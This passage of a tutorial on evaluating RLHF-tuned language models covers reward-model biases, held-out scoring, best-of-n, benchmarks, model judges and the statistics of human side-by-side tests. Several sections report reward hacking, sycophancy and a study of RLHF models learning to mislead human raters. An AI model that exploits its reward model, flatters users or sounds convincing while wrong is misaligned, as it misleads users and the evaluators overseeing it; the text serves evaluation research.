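- **Against doubt.** The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. The reward models gave wrong answers a higher score when the doubt was missing. When the correct answer carried the doubt, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.
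- **Towards agreement.** When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. These were all questions that the same reward model got right without the suggestion.
- **By position.** Moving the correct option to a different place in a list changed the results by 2% to 28%.
- **By style.** Scores rose or fell with how typical a text was of a particular language model. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, but for individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4.

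If reinforcement learning taught a model to drop its hedges and agree with the user, all five reward models would tend to score it higher, even if only one of them had been used in training. Fein and colleagues reduced the bias against expressions of doubt and the position bias by removing one direction from the reward model's internal activations. The same method failed for the bias toward agreement, because it also removed the reward for agreeing with users who were right.

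Other errors differ between reward models, and a held-out model is more useful for those. Even the direction of length bias varies, since some newer models penalise long answers. The five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied most closely generally favoured the anti-stereotypical sentence for race and religion and the stereotypical one for gender and profession, but they did not all lean the same way on a separate test of gendered pronouns. Averaging several held-out reward models can cancel errors that point in different directions, but it cannot remove a bias against hedging that they all share.

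Whether a reward model is really held out therefore needs checking. Stiennon and colleagues trained each new reward model on all the comparisons they had collected so far, so their earlier and later versions share much of their data. Using one version to check a model tuned against the other would be a weak test. A reward model with different labellers, prompts and base model is a better choice.

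The training and held-out reward scores are most informative when they disagree. If the training score rises by a point and the held-out score doesn't change, the tuned model has probably learned to exploit the reward model it was trained against. If both scores rise, either the answers are better or the two reward models share an error, and finding out which requires human labels.

### The base model's scores

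Training does not push the base model to exploit the reward model, but its scores have another problem. A reward model learns from answers shown to labellers, and these rarely include raw base-model output. The comparisons listed in the Reddit study involve human-written summaries, samples from supervised and PPO models, and best-of-n selections, but no samples from a model with pretraining alone.

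Reward models can give odd scores to kinds of text they weren't trained on. When Stiennon and colleagues tested theirs on artificial summaries, the 6.7B model scored a post's title above the same title written twice in only 58.4% of cases, compared with 84.6% for the smaller 1.3B model. But when they added "What should I do?" to the end of human-written summaries, the 1.3B model scored the altered version higher about two thirds of the time. Base models tend to produce copied titles, repetition and stray questions like these.

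In the reproduction by Huang and colleagues, the supervised model's summary scored 3.3 points higher than the base model's rambling one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means 96% of people would prefer the supervised summary. Most people surely would, but the exact figure is much less certain, because a reward model trained on few such comparisons has had little chance to learn how large the gap should be.

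This affects the mean most, since a few very low scores can dominate it. The share of prompts won is a safer measure for comparisons with the base model. It also helps to report separate results for answers that ended on their own and answers that the token limit cut off. Comparing people's choices with the reward model's scores on a hundred or so pairs, each with one base answer and one supervised answer, would show whether the scores can be trusted here at all.

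### Best-of-n as a fourth arm

Best-of-n sampling is a good test of the reward score, as well as a control for what reinforcement learning added. It takes n answers from the supervised model for each prompt and keeps the one that the training reward model scores highest. These answers form a fourth set, alongside those from the base, supervised and RLHF-tuned models, which the reward model has improved through selection instead of reinforcement learning. Selection depends only on the order of the scores, so the reward model's scale has no effect.

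The distance from the supervised model has an exact formula, as long as no two answers tie:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To see why, let u be the fraction of the supervised model's answers that score below a given answer. Choosing the best of n multiplies that answer's probability by n u^(n−1). KL is the average logarithm of this factor over the chosen answers, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so KL is log n − (n − 1)/n.

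Best-of-n sampling gives a KL of 0.64 at n = 4, 1.84 at n = 16 and only 10 at n = 60,000. To match the 19.0 of the PPO run at β = 0.05, a tester would need almost 500 million answers per prompt, which is impractical. Matching the two methods on KL would also be misleading, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same effect. KL therefore can't be used to tell which of two different methods has optimised harder.

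The training score is a better basis for comparing best-of-n and PPO than distance from the supervised model. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers judged summaries from the two methods to be of similar quality when their average scores were equal, even though PPO had moved further from the supervised model. Gao and colleagues also found that the two methods looked more alike on this measure, but reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores and later reached a higher peak gold score.

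The tester should choose n so that the best-of-n answers score about the same on the training reward model as the RLHF-tuned model's answers, then compare the two sets using a held-out reward model and human judges. Suppose both sets gain 1.5 points on the training reward model. If people prefer the best-of-n answers to ordinary supervised ones 63% of the time, but the RLHF-tuned answers only 55% of the time, reinforcement learning has produced less real improvement for the same gain in score.

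The n answers have to differ, so this arm cannot run at temperature 0. Stiennon and colleagues sampled at 0.7, and the ordinary supervised answers should use the same temperature in this part of the test. The tester can study many values of n with one large pool of answers per prompt by averaging the result over all possible subsets of each size. This is far less noisy than drawing a new sample for every n.

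Choosing answers by reward score can also give worse results even when the number of answers is ordinary. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used reward models to pick from up to 32 answers to problems with checkable solutions. On a set of programming tasks, many of the reward models picked worse answers as the number to choose from grew.

### How well benchmarks predict a good reward model

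A tester choosing a held-out reward model will probably start with a benchmark. Most benchmarks contain prompts with a known better answer and report how often the reward model scores that answer highest. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives one correct answer and three wrong ones for most of its 1,865 prompts, so random guessing would score 25% on those prompts. The best reward model at publication averaged 84.1% across six areas but only 66.3% on following precise instructions.

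Frick and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether such scores predict anything outside the benchmark. They used each of nine reward models to choose training pairs for the same Llama 3.1 8B model, trained it on those pairs with DPO, and put the nine tuned models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers. After 12,190 votes, five of the tuned models had a higher rating than the original Llama and four had a slightly lower one. The model tuned with the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters, had the lowest rating of the nine, although the bottom four were too close to separate.

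The best predictor of the final ratings was a reward model's accuracy on human preferences, particularly on its weakest kinds of prompt, where the correlation reached about 0.8. Scores on the original RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, correlated negatively with the ratings. However, the researchers tried many measures on only nine reward models. With a sample that small, their headline correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95.

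Newer results are less encouraging. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train four language models with each of 13 reward models, and measured the improvement with another reward model. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They argue that this is partly because accuracy counts every mistake equally. A wrong score on an answer that the language model almost never writes does no harm. A score that is too low for a mediocre answer can even help, because it keeps training from settling on that answer.

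They therefore proposed a version of accuracy that does not count a wrong ranking as an error if all the worse answers still score below the language model's current average, since training will not move the model towards those answers. This version usually predicted the outcome better, but the correlation remained weak. Accuracy on the training prompts was also a much better predictor than accuracy on RewardBench 2.

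*RewardBench 2* reports that its scores correlate strongly with best-of-n results and less strongly with PPO results. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model built on a different model family from the one in training could lead to much worse results, whatever its benchmark score. Scores on an earlier benchmark, *RM-Bench* (2024), also tracked best-of-n gains in code and mathematics, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a closer link than other benchmarks for preferences that differ between users. For reward models that write out their reasons before judging, *R-Align* (2026) found correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 between accuracy and results after RLHF. A score that also checked the reasons reached a correlation of 0.95 on one of the datasets. These reward models often seem to reach the right judgement for bad reasons, which matters when another model is trained on their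 judgements.

These studies all examine which reward model is best for training. A tester comparing finished models instead needs a reward model that ranks them correctly, which can be easier to achieve. On the preference data of Frick and colleagues, one 70B reward model agreed with individual human choices only 67% of the time but ranked 20 language models almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Errors on single prompts largely cancel out over thousands of prompts. However, how well a reward model ranked language models had almost no correlation with how well it worked in training.

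This result supports held-out scoring, with two reservations. The 20 models differed widely in strength, while a supervised model and its tuned successor may be close. Errors also cancel only if they are unrelated to the models being compared, which is not the case when reinforcement learning teaches a model to exploit a bias that the reward models share. A benchmark score can't show whether either problem affects a particular pair, so the tester should check the reward model against human choices on that pair's answers, as a later section describes.

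### Language models as judges

Many testers now ask a general language model to pick the better of two answers. The judge needs no training on preferences and can explain its choice, but it is still an automatic scorer that makes errors. In the 2024 tests by Frick and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed with human choices 67.7% of the time, about one point more than the best reward model. The judge's prompt made a larger difference. GPT-4o mini scored 66.5% with one published prompt and 62.8% with another. On *RewardBench 2*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below the leading reward model overall but well above it in mathematics, at 89.8% against 77.6%.

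A judge's verdicts can also depend on the order of the answers, so each pair should be judged in both orders. A harder problem is that language models tend to favour their own output and text that resembles it. None of the three models under test should therefore be the judge, but the tuned model can still resemble the judge if its developers trained it on the judge's answers or used the judge's verdicts as rewards. If they used the verdicts as rewards, the judge was the training reward model, and its preference for the tuned model is open to the same objection.

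## How people judge two answers side by side

In a side-by-side test, a person reads a prompt and two answers to it, one from each model, and picks the better answer. The tester repeats this over many prompts and calculates a win rate, counting each tie as half a win. Reward models and model judges are both used to predict this kind of choice, so researchers usually treat the person's choice as the ground truth.

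The main alternative to comparing two answers is to rate one at a time. Stiennon and colleagues used both methods. In comparisons, labellers marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. In ratings, they gave each summary 1 to 7 points for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. Comparisons can reveal small differences that ratings miss, because two answers of slightly different quality may both get 5 out of 7. A strict rater and a lenient one can also choose the same answer even when their ratings would differ. But a comparison doesn't show whether the preferred answer is good.

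Direct scores and pairwise choices usually agree, but they can conflict. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), experts' direct scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with scores worked out from people's pairwise choices. However, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 1971 in which people chose one option but rated the other higher. The tester should therefore decide which method gives the main result before collecting any judgements.

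### Designing the test

The wording of the question determines what the win rate measures. Asking raters which answer they would prefer to receive measures their taste, while asking which is more accurate measures their judgement of the facts. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a vague word like "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Written criteria reduce this ambiguity. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) told raters to judge correctness first and to consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only if the answers were otherwise tied.

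Hiding the models' names stops raters from voting on reputation. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a public site where users submit a data analysis task and compare two finished reports. The user chooses one of the two models, but the site shuffles the reports and reveals the names only after the vote. Labels can affect judgement even when the text stays the same. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that telling people whether a human or an AI wrote a comment biased how they judged its logic.

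Randomly choosing which answer appears on the left protects the comparison from raters' preference for one side. Suppose two models are equally good, but raters automatically pick the right-hand answer in 10% of cases. If the tuned model is always on the right, it will win those cases plus half of the remaining 90%, for a total of 55%. Random placement brings its expected win rate back to 50%. Raters can't correct for this bias themselves. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and none of them mentioned position as a reason.

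Raters also need a way to say that neither answer is better. Without a tie option they have to guess, which adds noise and pulls the win rate towards 50%. A separate "both bad" option shows how often the preferred answer would still have been useless. Raters differ widely in how they use these options. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), three assessors compared a supervised model with a baseline on the same 150 prompts. One chose "both fail" 32% of the time and the others about 5%. The supervised model won outright on 35% to 61% of all prompts, depending on the assessor. Among only the pairs where the assessor picked a winner, it won 73% to 83%, a much narrower range.

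A tester should report ties, because dropping them makes a lead look larger. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), two model judges compared 400 pairs of answers. On the 148 pairs where both judges picked the same answer, the new method won 104 to 44, or 70%. Over all 400 pairs, counting each tie as half a win, its win rate was 58% with one judge and 61% with the other.

Trained raters and real users each have advantages. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers paid training, kept those who were fast enough and agreed often enough with the researchers, and occasionally discussed disagreements with them in one-on-one video calls. Labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before they read the post and compared the two summaries, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. This training and selection makes judgements more consistent, but labellers also learn the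 researchers' taste. The 779 users who voted on DSArena knew what they wanted from their own data, but they chose to take part and nobody trained them to check the analysis.

Experts and ordinary crowd workers can reach different verdicts on the same pair of answers. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) studied a dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts had judged each pair. On the 2,885 pairs where the two members of each group agreed, experts and crowd workers gave different verdicts on 23.6%, including 9.2% where they named opposite winners. These disagreements largely cancelled out, and both groups ranked the six models in the same order. But changing groups typically moved a model's win rate by about 2 percentage points, so a gap of 2 or 3 points between a supervised model and its RLHF-tuned successor may depend on who did the judging.

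Raters' standards can also drift as they gain experience or new people join. To detect this, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. A change in how often raters preferred one to the other would have suggested that their standards had shifted, but the rate stayed about the same. This check needs many comparisons. With 100 per batch, the rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a change between two batches has to exceed 14 points to stand out from chance. Mixing all the models into every batch also helps, because any drift then affects them equally.

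Repeating pairs tests whether individual raters are consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked raters to score how similar two answers were. It repeated some pairs in reverse order and included pairs of identical answers, which received the top score in 46 of 48 cases. Identical pairs identify inattentive raters, but passing this check doesn't show that someone can judge a hard pair.

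### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two raters make the same choice. It can look high by chance, especially if one answer usually wins. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater chose at random but gave each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it equals p_e, the level expected by chance.

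Suppose two raters judge 100 pairs and each prefers the tuned model in 80. They agree on 74 pairs. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.74 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.19, which is poor despite the 74% agreement.

Kappa also depends on how the tester labels the choices. If the labels are "left" and "right" instead of the models' names, random placement makes each label about equally common. Chance agreement is then 0.5, and the same 74 matching choices give a kappa of 0.48. A report should therefore give the raw agreement and the labels as well as kappa.

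In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, when comparing pairs of summaries from the 1.3B supervised model, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. These figures exclude cases where someone had no preference. Assuming 50% agreement by chance, the kappas are about 0.54 and 0.46. The margins of error were 2 and 4 points, so labellers didn't clearly agree with researchers more often than researchers agreed with one another.

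On training pairs with enough labels, the majority choice of three labellers agreed with a researcher 77% of the time, up from 72% for a single labeller. Independent errors would produce roughly this gain. If everyone picks the better summary 83% of the time, two people agree on 0.83² + 0.17² = 72% of pairs. A majority of three would be right 92% of the time and agree with a single researcher on 78% of pairs. Even a panel that was always right would agree with that researcher only 83% of the time, so low agreement with one expert may reflect the expert's errors.

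Rater errors also make a real difference between models look smaller. If the tuned model's answer is better on 70% of prompts and raters are right 83% of the time, its measured win rate will be about 63%. Taking the majority vote of three raters would raise this to 67%.

### Why close pairs produce disagreement

Two people can judge carefully and still disagree about which answer is better, especially when the answers are close in quality. If each has a probability p of preferring the better answer, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this is 79% for a quality gap of 2 points but only 53% for a gap of 0.5, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

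Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed on about 80% of the easiest pairs, which compared a supervised model's summary with a human-written one, and about 65% of the hardest, which compared two samples from the same RLHF-tuned model. When the researchers discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion can show why people disagree, but the resulting judgements are no longer independent. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) reports a similar gap for corrections of grammatical errors. Human raters reached a consensus on 62% of the pairs that three model judges had found clear and on 38% of those on which the judges had disagreed.

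How often judges disagree depends on how close the two answers are, which may have little to do with the models' average strength. Jha found that experts and crowd workers disagreed about as often when the two models differed greatly in overall quality as when they were close. A strong model can write a poor answer to a particular prompt, and two unequal models can write nearly the same answer.

Much of the disagreement between raters is about whether a difference is large enough to matter. In 63% of the disagreements between human raters in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), one rater called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. Pairs of raters in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) gave exactly the same verdict only 44% of the time but avoided opposite choices 90% of the time. A supervised model and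 its RLHF-tuned successor often write similar answers, so comparing them is likely to produce many ties and modest agreement. Reporting how often raters pick opposite winners shows whether the disagreement is serious.

### How many prompts are enough

If the models are equally good, each decisive pair (one that isn't a tie) is like the toss of a fair coin. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs roughly

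n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (4d²)

decisive pairs, where d is the distance from 50%. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, known as power. Detecting 55% takes about 780 decisive pairs, and detecting 60% takes about 195. Halving the difference quadruples the number needed. Ties raise the cost further: if raters call 40% of pairs a tie, the tester needs about 1,300 prompts to get 780 decisive ones.

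Small tests often fail to confirm differences that may be real. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), two people compared texts that a model judge had accepted with texts it had rejected. On the 46 pairs where both people agreed on a winner, they preferred the accepted text 29 times (63%), but the p-value was 0.10. Reliably detecting a preference of that size would take about 116 pairs.

### A worked example with 150 prompts

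In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed three people 150 pairs of answers. Each pair had one answer from a model before reinforcement learning and one from the same model afterwards, in random order, and the raters didn't know which was which. They were asked to choose the answer that better satisfied the prompt, considering factors such as completeness, factuality and writing quality, or to call a tie.

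| Rater | Tuned model wins | Tie | Tuned model loses | Win rate, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 58 | 15 | 70.7% |
| 2 | 82 | 51 | 17 | 71.7% |
| 3 | 68 | 70 | 12 | 68.7% |
| Majority | 76 | 61 | 13 | 71.0% |

The sign test ignores ties and asks how likely a fair coin would be to give a split at least this uneven. The first rater made 92 decisive choices and preferred the tuned model in 77 of them, or 84%. The probability of at least 77 heads or at least 77 tails in 92 tosses is

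p = 2 × Σ C(92, i) / 2⁹², summed over i from 77 to 92

which comes to about 3 in 100 billion. The order of the columns matters here. Anyone who mistook the 58 ties for losses would compare 77 with 58, get a p-value of about 0.12 and conclude that the test had found nothing.

Chance therefore doesn't plausibly explain this rater's preference. The other two raters lean the same way, differing mainly in how often they called a tie. But the tiny p-value doesn't mean the improvement is huge. The first rater's win rate is 71%, counting ties as half a win, with a 95% interval of roughly 65% to 76%, and the majority saw no clear winner on two fifths of the prompts.

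The test is also weak evidence of what RLHF adds in general. Weng and colleagues call their starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the "base policy", but it had already been trained on a larger model's answers, so this isn't a comparison with a base model. Their reward came from model-written criteria, an overall score by a model judge and automatic checks, and they trained no reward model on human choices. The raters were three non-experts from within the organisation. They answered a single overall question, so we can't tell whether they preferred an answer for its content, its presentation or its length. Weng and colleagues treat the exercise as a diagnostic check.

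### The prompt is the unit of analysis

The three raters made 450 judgements, but it would be a mistake to run the sign test on 450 independent choices. If the tuned model happened to write an excellent answer to one prompt, all three raters would probably prefer it, and the tester would count the same lucky answer three times. With n prompts, k raters per prompt and a correlation ρ between judgements of the same pair, the judgements are worth about

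nk / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. If ρ is 0.5, the 450 judgements are worth 225. The simplest remedy is to reduce each prompt to one result, either the majority verdict or the average score, and then run the test on 150 results. Another is the bootstrap. The tester draws 150 prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the judgements for each, recalculates the win rate and repeats this thousands of times to see how much it varies.

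As with repeated answers, adding prompts usually helps more than adding raters for the same number of judgements. In the earlier example, where the tuned model is better on 70% of prompts and raters are right 83% of the time, the expected lead is 5.6 standard errors with 450 prompts and one rater each, but only 4.1 with 150 prompts and three raters each. Measuring agreement still requires several raters on a subset of prompts.

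Prompts can be related too. The 150 prompts in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* came from three teams. The supervised model won 64%, 94% and 82% of the time on one team's prompts, depending on the assessor, but only 18%, 44% and 38% on another team's. The overall win rate therefore depends heavily on how many prompts came from each team, and adding more from the same three teams wouldn't show how the model does on a fourth team's prompts.

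Raters may also make the same errors. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that long or distressing work could shift many raters' judgements in the same direction. They propose ways to test this but offer no evidence yet that it happens. If it does, hiring more people under the same conditions would not remove the bias, and high agreement among raters would not reveal it.

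### When people prefer the wrong answer

So far we have assumed that the answer people choose is the better one. This is nearly true by definition for matters of taste, but it can be false for matters of fact, because a rater may not notice an error.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They had models answer the same kinds of prompt either cautiously or assertively, asked crowd workers to mark factual errors, and carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The crowd workers missed more errors in the assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers with a normal tone, while the researchers found fewer. In a separate part of the study, a refusal lowered the overall score much more than a factual error did. A single preference score can therefore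 hide a decline in accuracy.

RLHF could make this worse by teaching a model to sound right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a program. Their approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after RLHF, but the models were hardly more accurate. In one version of the reading task, people accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% afterwards. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. People judged each answer on its own, so the study doesn't show how often they would prefer a wrong answer to a correct one side by side.

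In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious flaws in the training behind this result. The code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward model was never given the story at all. The model in training could therefore learn to sound convincing but not to be right. When Chandna and colleagues restored the text, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

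Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply printed with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argue that cutting long texts is common in practice, and that real raters can't check a long source for every answer either. The second point has some merit, but a model that can't read the story doesn't represent ordinary RLHF well. The critics reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. The finding that people approved more of the wrong answers from these particular models still stands, but it is weak evidence that standard RLHF usually has this effect.

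The evidence that people like agreement is stronger. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering answers 9% higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Participants were more likely to say that the flattering assistant understood them best, but not that it gave the most useful advice. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated their satisfaction with an assistant that had an objective manner at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version.

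*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that ratings rose as answers became more supportive but fell once the flattery was excessive. A model that learns to agree with users slightly too often could therefore gain votes, while one that flatters them excessively would probably lose votes.

### Choices with no settled preference behind them

Sometimes a rater has no real preference but chooses anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in people's ratings of how harmful prompts were. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. Questions about harm and values are especially prone to this problem. The researchers accept that choices between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer probably reflect real preferences. They suggest looking for judgements that stay the same over time and when the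 question is reworded.

In Wu's experiment, fifty people chose between pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected and described it as their choice, without telling them about the swap. They failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, and many praised the answer they had rejected. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet.

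The experiment is evidence against relying on raters' stated reasons. A tester who asks "why did you prefer this one?" may get an explanation that had nothing to do with the vote. But the experiment doesn't prove that the original choices were random. The explanation page showed only one answer, so people had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked, and some of their explanations still matched the original choice. Having people judge some pairs again on another day is a better test of whether their preferences are stable.

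### Better judges, more time and separate questions

Expert raters can catch errors that ordinary raters miss, but they often disagree with each other. In Jha's data, the two experts judging a pair gave different verdicts 50.1% of the time, counting a tie as a verdict. Expertise helps most when raters are checking facts in a subject they know, and it doesn't make them better judges of whether a reply is too blunt.

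Raters' time and access to sources matter as much. For *Truth in Contrast* (2026), two people with web access checked 109 claims from English biographies and agreed on 88.1% of them, with a kappa of 0.73. Stiennon and colleagues reported much lower agreement for summaries, though checking one claim is also easier than choosing between two whole texts. A tester comparing factual answers should give raters the source text or a reference answer, enough time to use it, and a "can't tell" option for answers they can't verify.

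Asking about accuracy and style separately keeps one from influencing the score for the other, but only if raters can judge the two separately. Hosking and colleagues showed raters some answers to a different prompt. The raters correctly marked these as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors in them, although the answers' accuracy had not changed. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) similarly found that experts distinguished between four aspects of a summary's quality, while crowd workers barely did.

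It is safer to have different people judge preference and accuracy. One group chooses the answer it would rather receive, and another checks the claims in each answer against sources without knowing which answer won. For example, the first group might prefer the tuned model 64% of the time, while the second finds factual errors in 18% of the tuned model's answers and 11% of the supervised model's. The tester should publish both results, because readers who saw only the 64% would not learn that the preferred model makes more mistakes.

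## Checking answers against a stated preference

To check whether a model did as it was told, the tester writes down a preference before the test, such as "answer in no more than two sentences", and counts the share of answers that satisfy it. This share is the model's agreement with the stated preference, or its compliance rate. The preference has to come first because anyone who has already read the answers can choose a standard that makes a favoured model win. Compliance is measured separately from which answer people like, which a vote shows, and which answer is accurate, which a fact check shows.

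### Compliance, votes and reward-model accuracy

Suppose two models answer 100 questions under the two-sentence limit. Model A follows the limit on 90 questions and model B on 40. Readers then compare the answers without seeing the limit, and prefer B's on 60 questions because the longer answers explain more. Model A has a compliance rate of 90% but a win rate of 40%, so reporting only one of these figures would be misleading.

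On 70 of the 100 questions, a reward model might give the higher score to the answer that readers chose. Its accuracy would then be 70%, which measures how well it predicts readers' votes, not whether either language model kept to two sentences. A reward model with perfect accuracy would still favour model B on 60 questions, as readers did.

Compliance can conflict even with what the user has just asked for. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe a test case in which a developer sets up a "HaikuBot" that must always reply with a single haiku. A user asks it for three romantic haiku to choose from. Only an answer with one haiku complies, but the user would presumably vote for an answer with three.

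A reward model's accuracy is also a weak guide to the results of training when the goal is to follow a user's preferences. Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7B model to fit its answers to a user's profile, using either a conventional reward model or one that writes a critique before scoring. The 14B versions of the two reward models had similar accuracy on a benchmark of personalised answers, at 78.7% and 80.6%. But the model trained with the conventional reward model had a length-controlled win rate of 51.8% against GPT-4o, compared with 59.5% for the model trained with critiques, and its answers were more than twice as long.

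### Measuring compliance

The tester first turns the preference into criteria that can be checked. "Be brief" is too vague, so it becomes "no more than two sentences". The tester also decides in advance how to treat bullet points, headings and empty answers. A preference with several parts needs a criterion for each, or a failure on one part won't show in the total. Guo and Wolfe divided OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, into 225 specific points. They wrote 596 test prompts, each with a short note on what would count as compliance.

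Each answer is then scored on its own. A program can count sentences, though it must not treat "Dr." as the end of one. A classifier can estimate whether the tone is positive. Criteria that call for judgement, such as "present both sides fairly", need a human rater or a language model as judge. If the scorer uses a scale, the pass mark affects the result. Guo and Wolfe had a model give each answer five scores from 1 to 7 and counted the answer as compliant only if the median was 6 or 7.

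The tester next checks the scorer on answers that people have labelled. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark of unusual instructions, compared a model judge's scores with scores verified by human experts. The judge was right 88% of the time at first. Choosing the best judge and prompt for each type of instruction, and adding examples, raised this to 98%. Picking the best of several judges on one set of answers overstates the winner's accuracy, so the tester should measure the final accuracy on a fresh set.

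Scoring errors shrink the measured gap between two models, just as rater errors do in side-by-side votes. If the scorer is right with probability a on both compliant and non-compliant answers, the measured gap is the true gap times (2a − 1). A true gap of 25 points would appear as 19 points with an 88% accurate scorer and 24 points with a 98% accurate one. If the scorer makes more mistakes on one model's style than another's, the measured gap can also grow or reverse. The labelled sample should include answers from all three models, with wrongly passed and wrongly failed answers counted separately.

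Finally, the tester needs to know how often answers comply by chance. The base model's compliance rate gives some idea, since a base model may write two sentences simply because it reached a natural stopping point. Answers that hit the token limit need a separate count, because a cut-off answer can meet a length limit by accident. A more direct control is to run every model again without the instruction. The rating form in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (2025) includes this control by showing raters the same model's answers with and without the stated preference, side by side.

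### Reading 30%, 55% and 80%

In an invented test, the three models answer the same 400 questions. The table shows the share of answers that are at most two sentences long under each of three instructions.

| Instruction | Base | Supervised | RLHF-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than two sentences | 30% | 55% | 80% |
| Nothing about length | 28% | 30% | 70% |
| At least three sentences | 27% | 15% | 55% |

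The top row contains the compliance rates. Supervised fine-tuning and the later training each added 25 percentage points. But supervised fine-tuning removed about a third of the failures, cutting the failure rate from 70% to 45%, while the later training removed more than half of those left, cutting it from 45% to 20%. The tester should publish all three compliance rates so that readers can work out either comparison.

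Because the models answered the same questions, the uncertainty depends on the questions where only one of them complied. Suppose only the RLHF-tuned model complied on b = 120 questions, and only the supervised model on c = 20. With n = 400 questions, the difference is (b − c)/n, or 25 points, and its standard error is

√[ b + c − (b − c)² / n ] / n

which is 2.7 points. The 95% interval runs from about 20 to 30 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

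With no instruction about length (second row), the RLHF-tuned model already wrote short answers 70% of the time. The instruction raised its rate by only 10 points, compared with 25 for the supervised model and 2 for the base model. Most of the RLHF-tuned model's 80% therefore reflects a habit of writing short answers. Its smaller gain doesn't show that it is worse at following instructions than the supervised model, because its rate could rise by at most 30 points and the supervised model's by 70.

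### The reversal test

A tester can check whether a model is following a stated preference or would have answered that way anyway by also asking for the opposite. A model that always writes two sentences scores 100% when told to be short and 0% when told to write more, while a model that follows instructions scores well both times.

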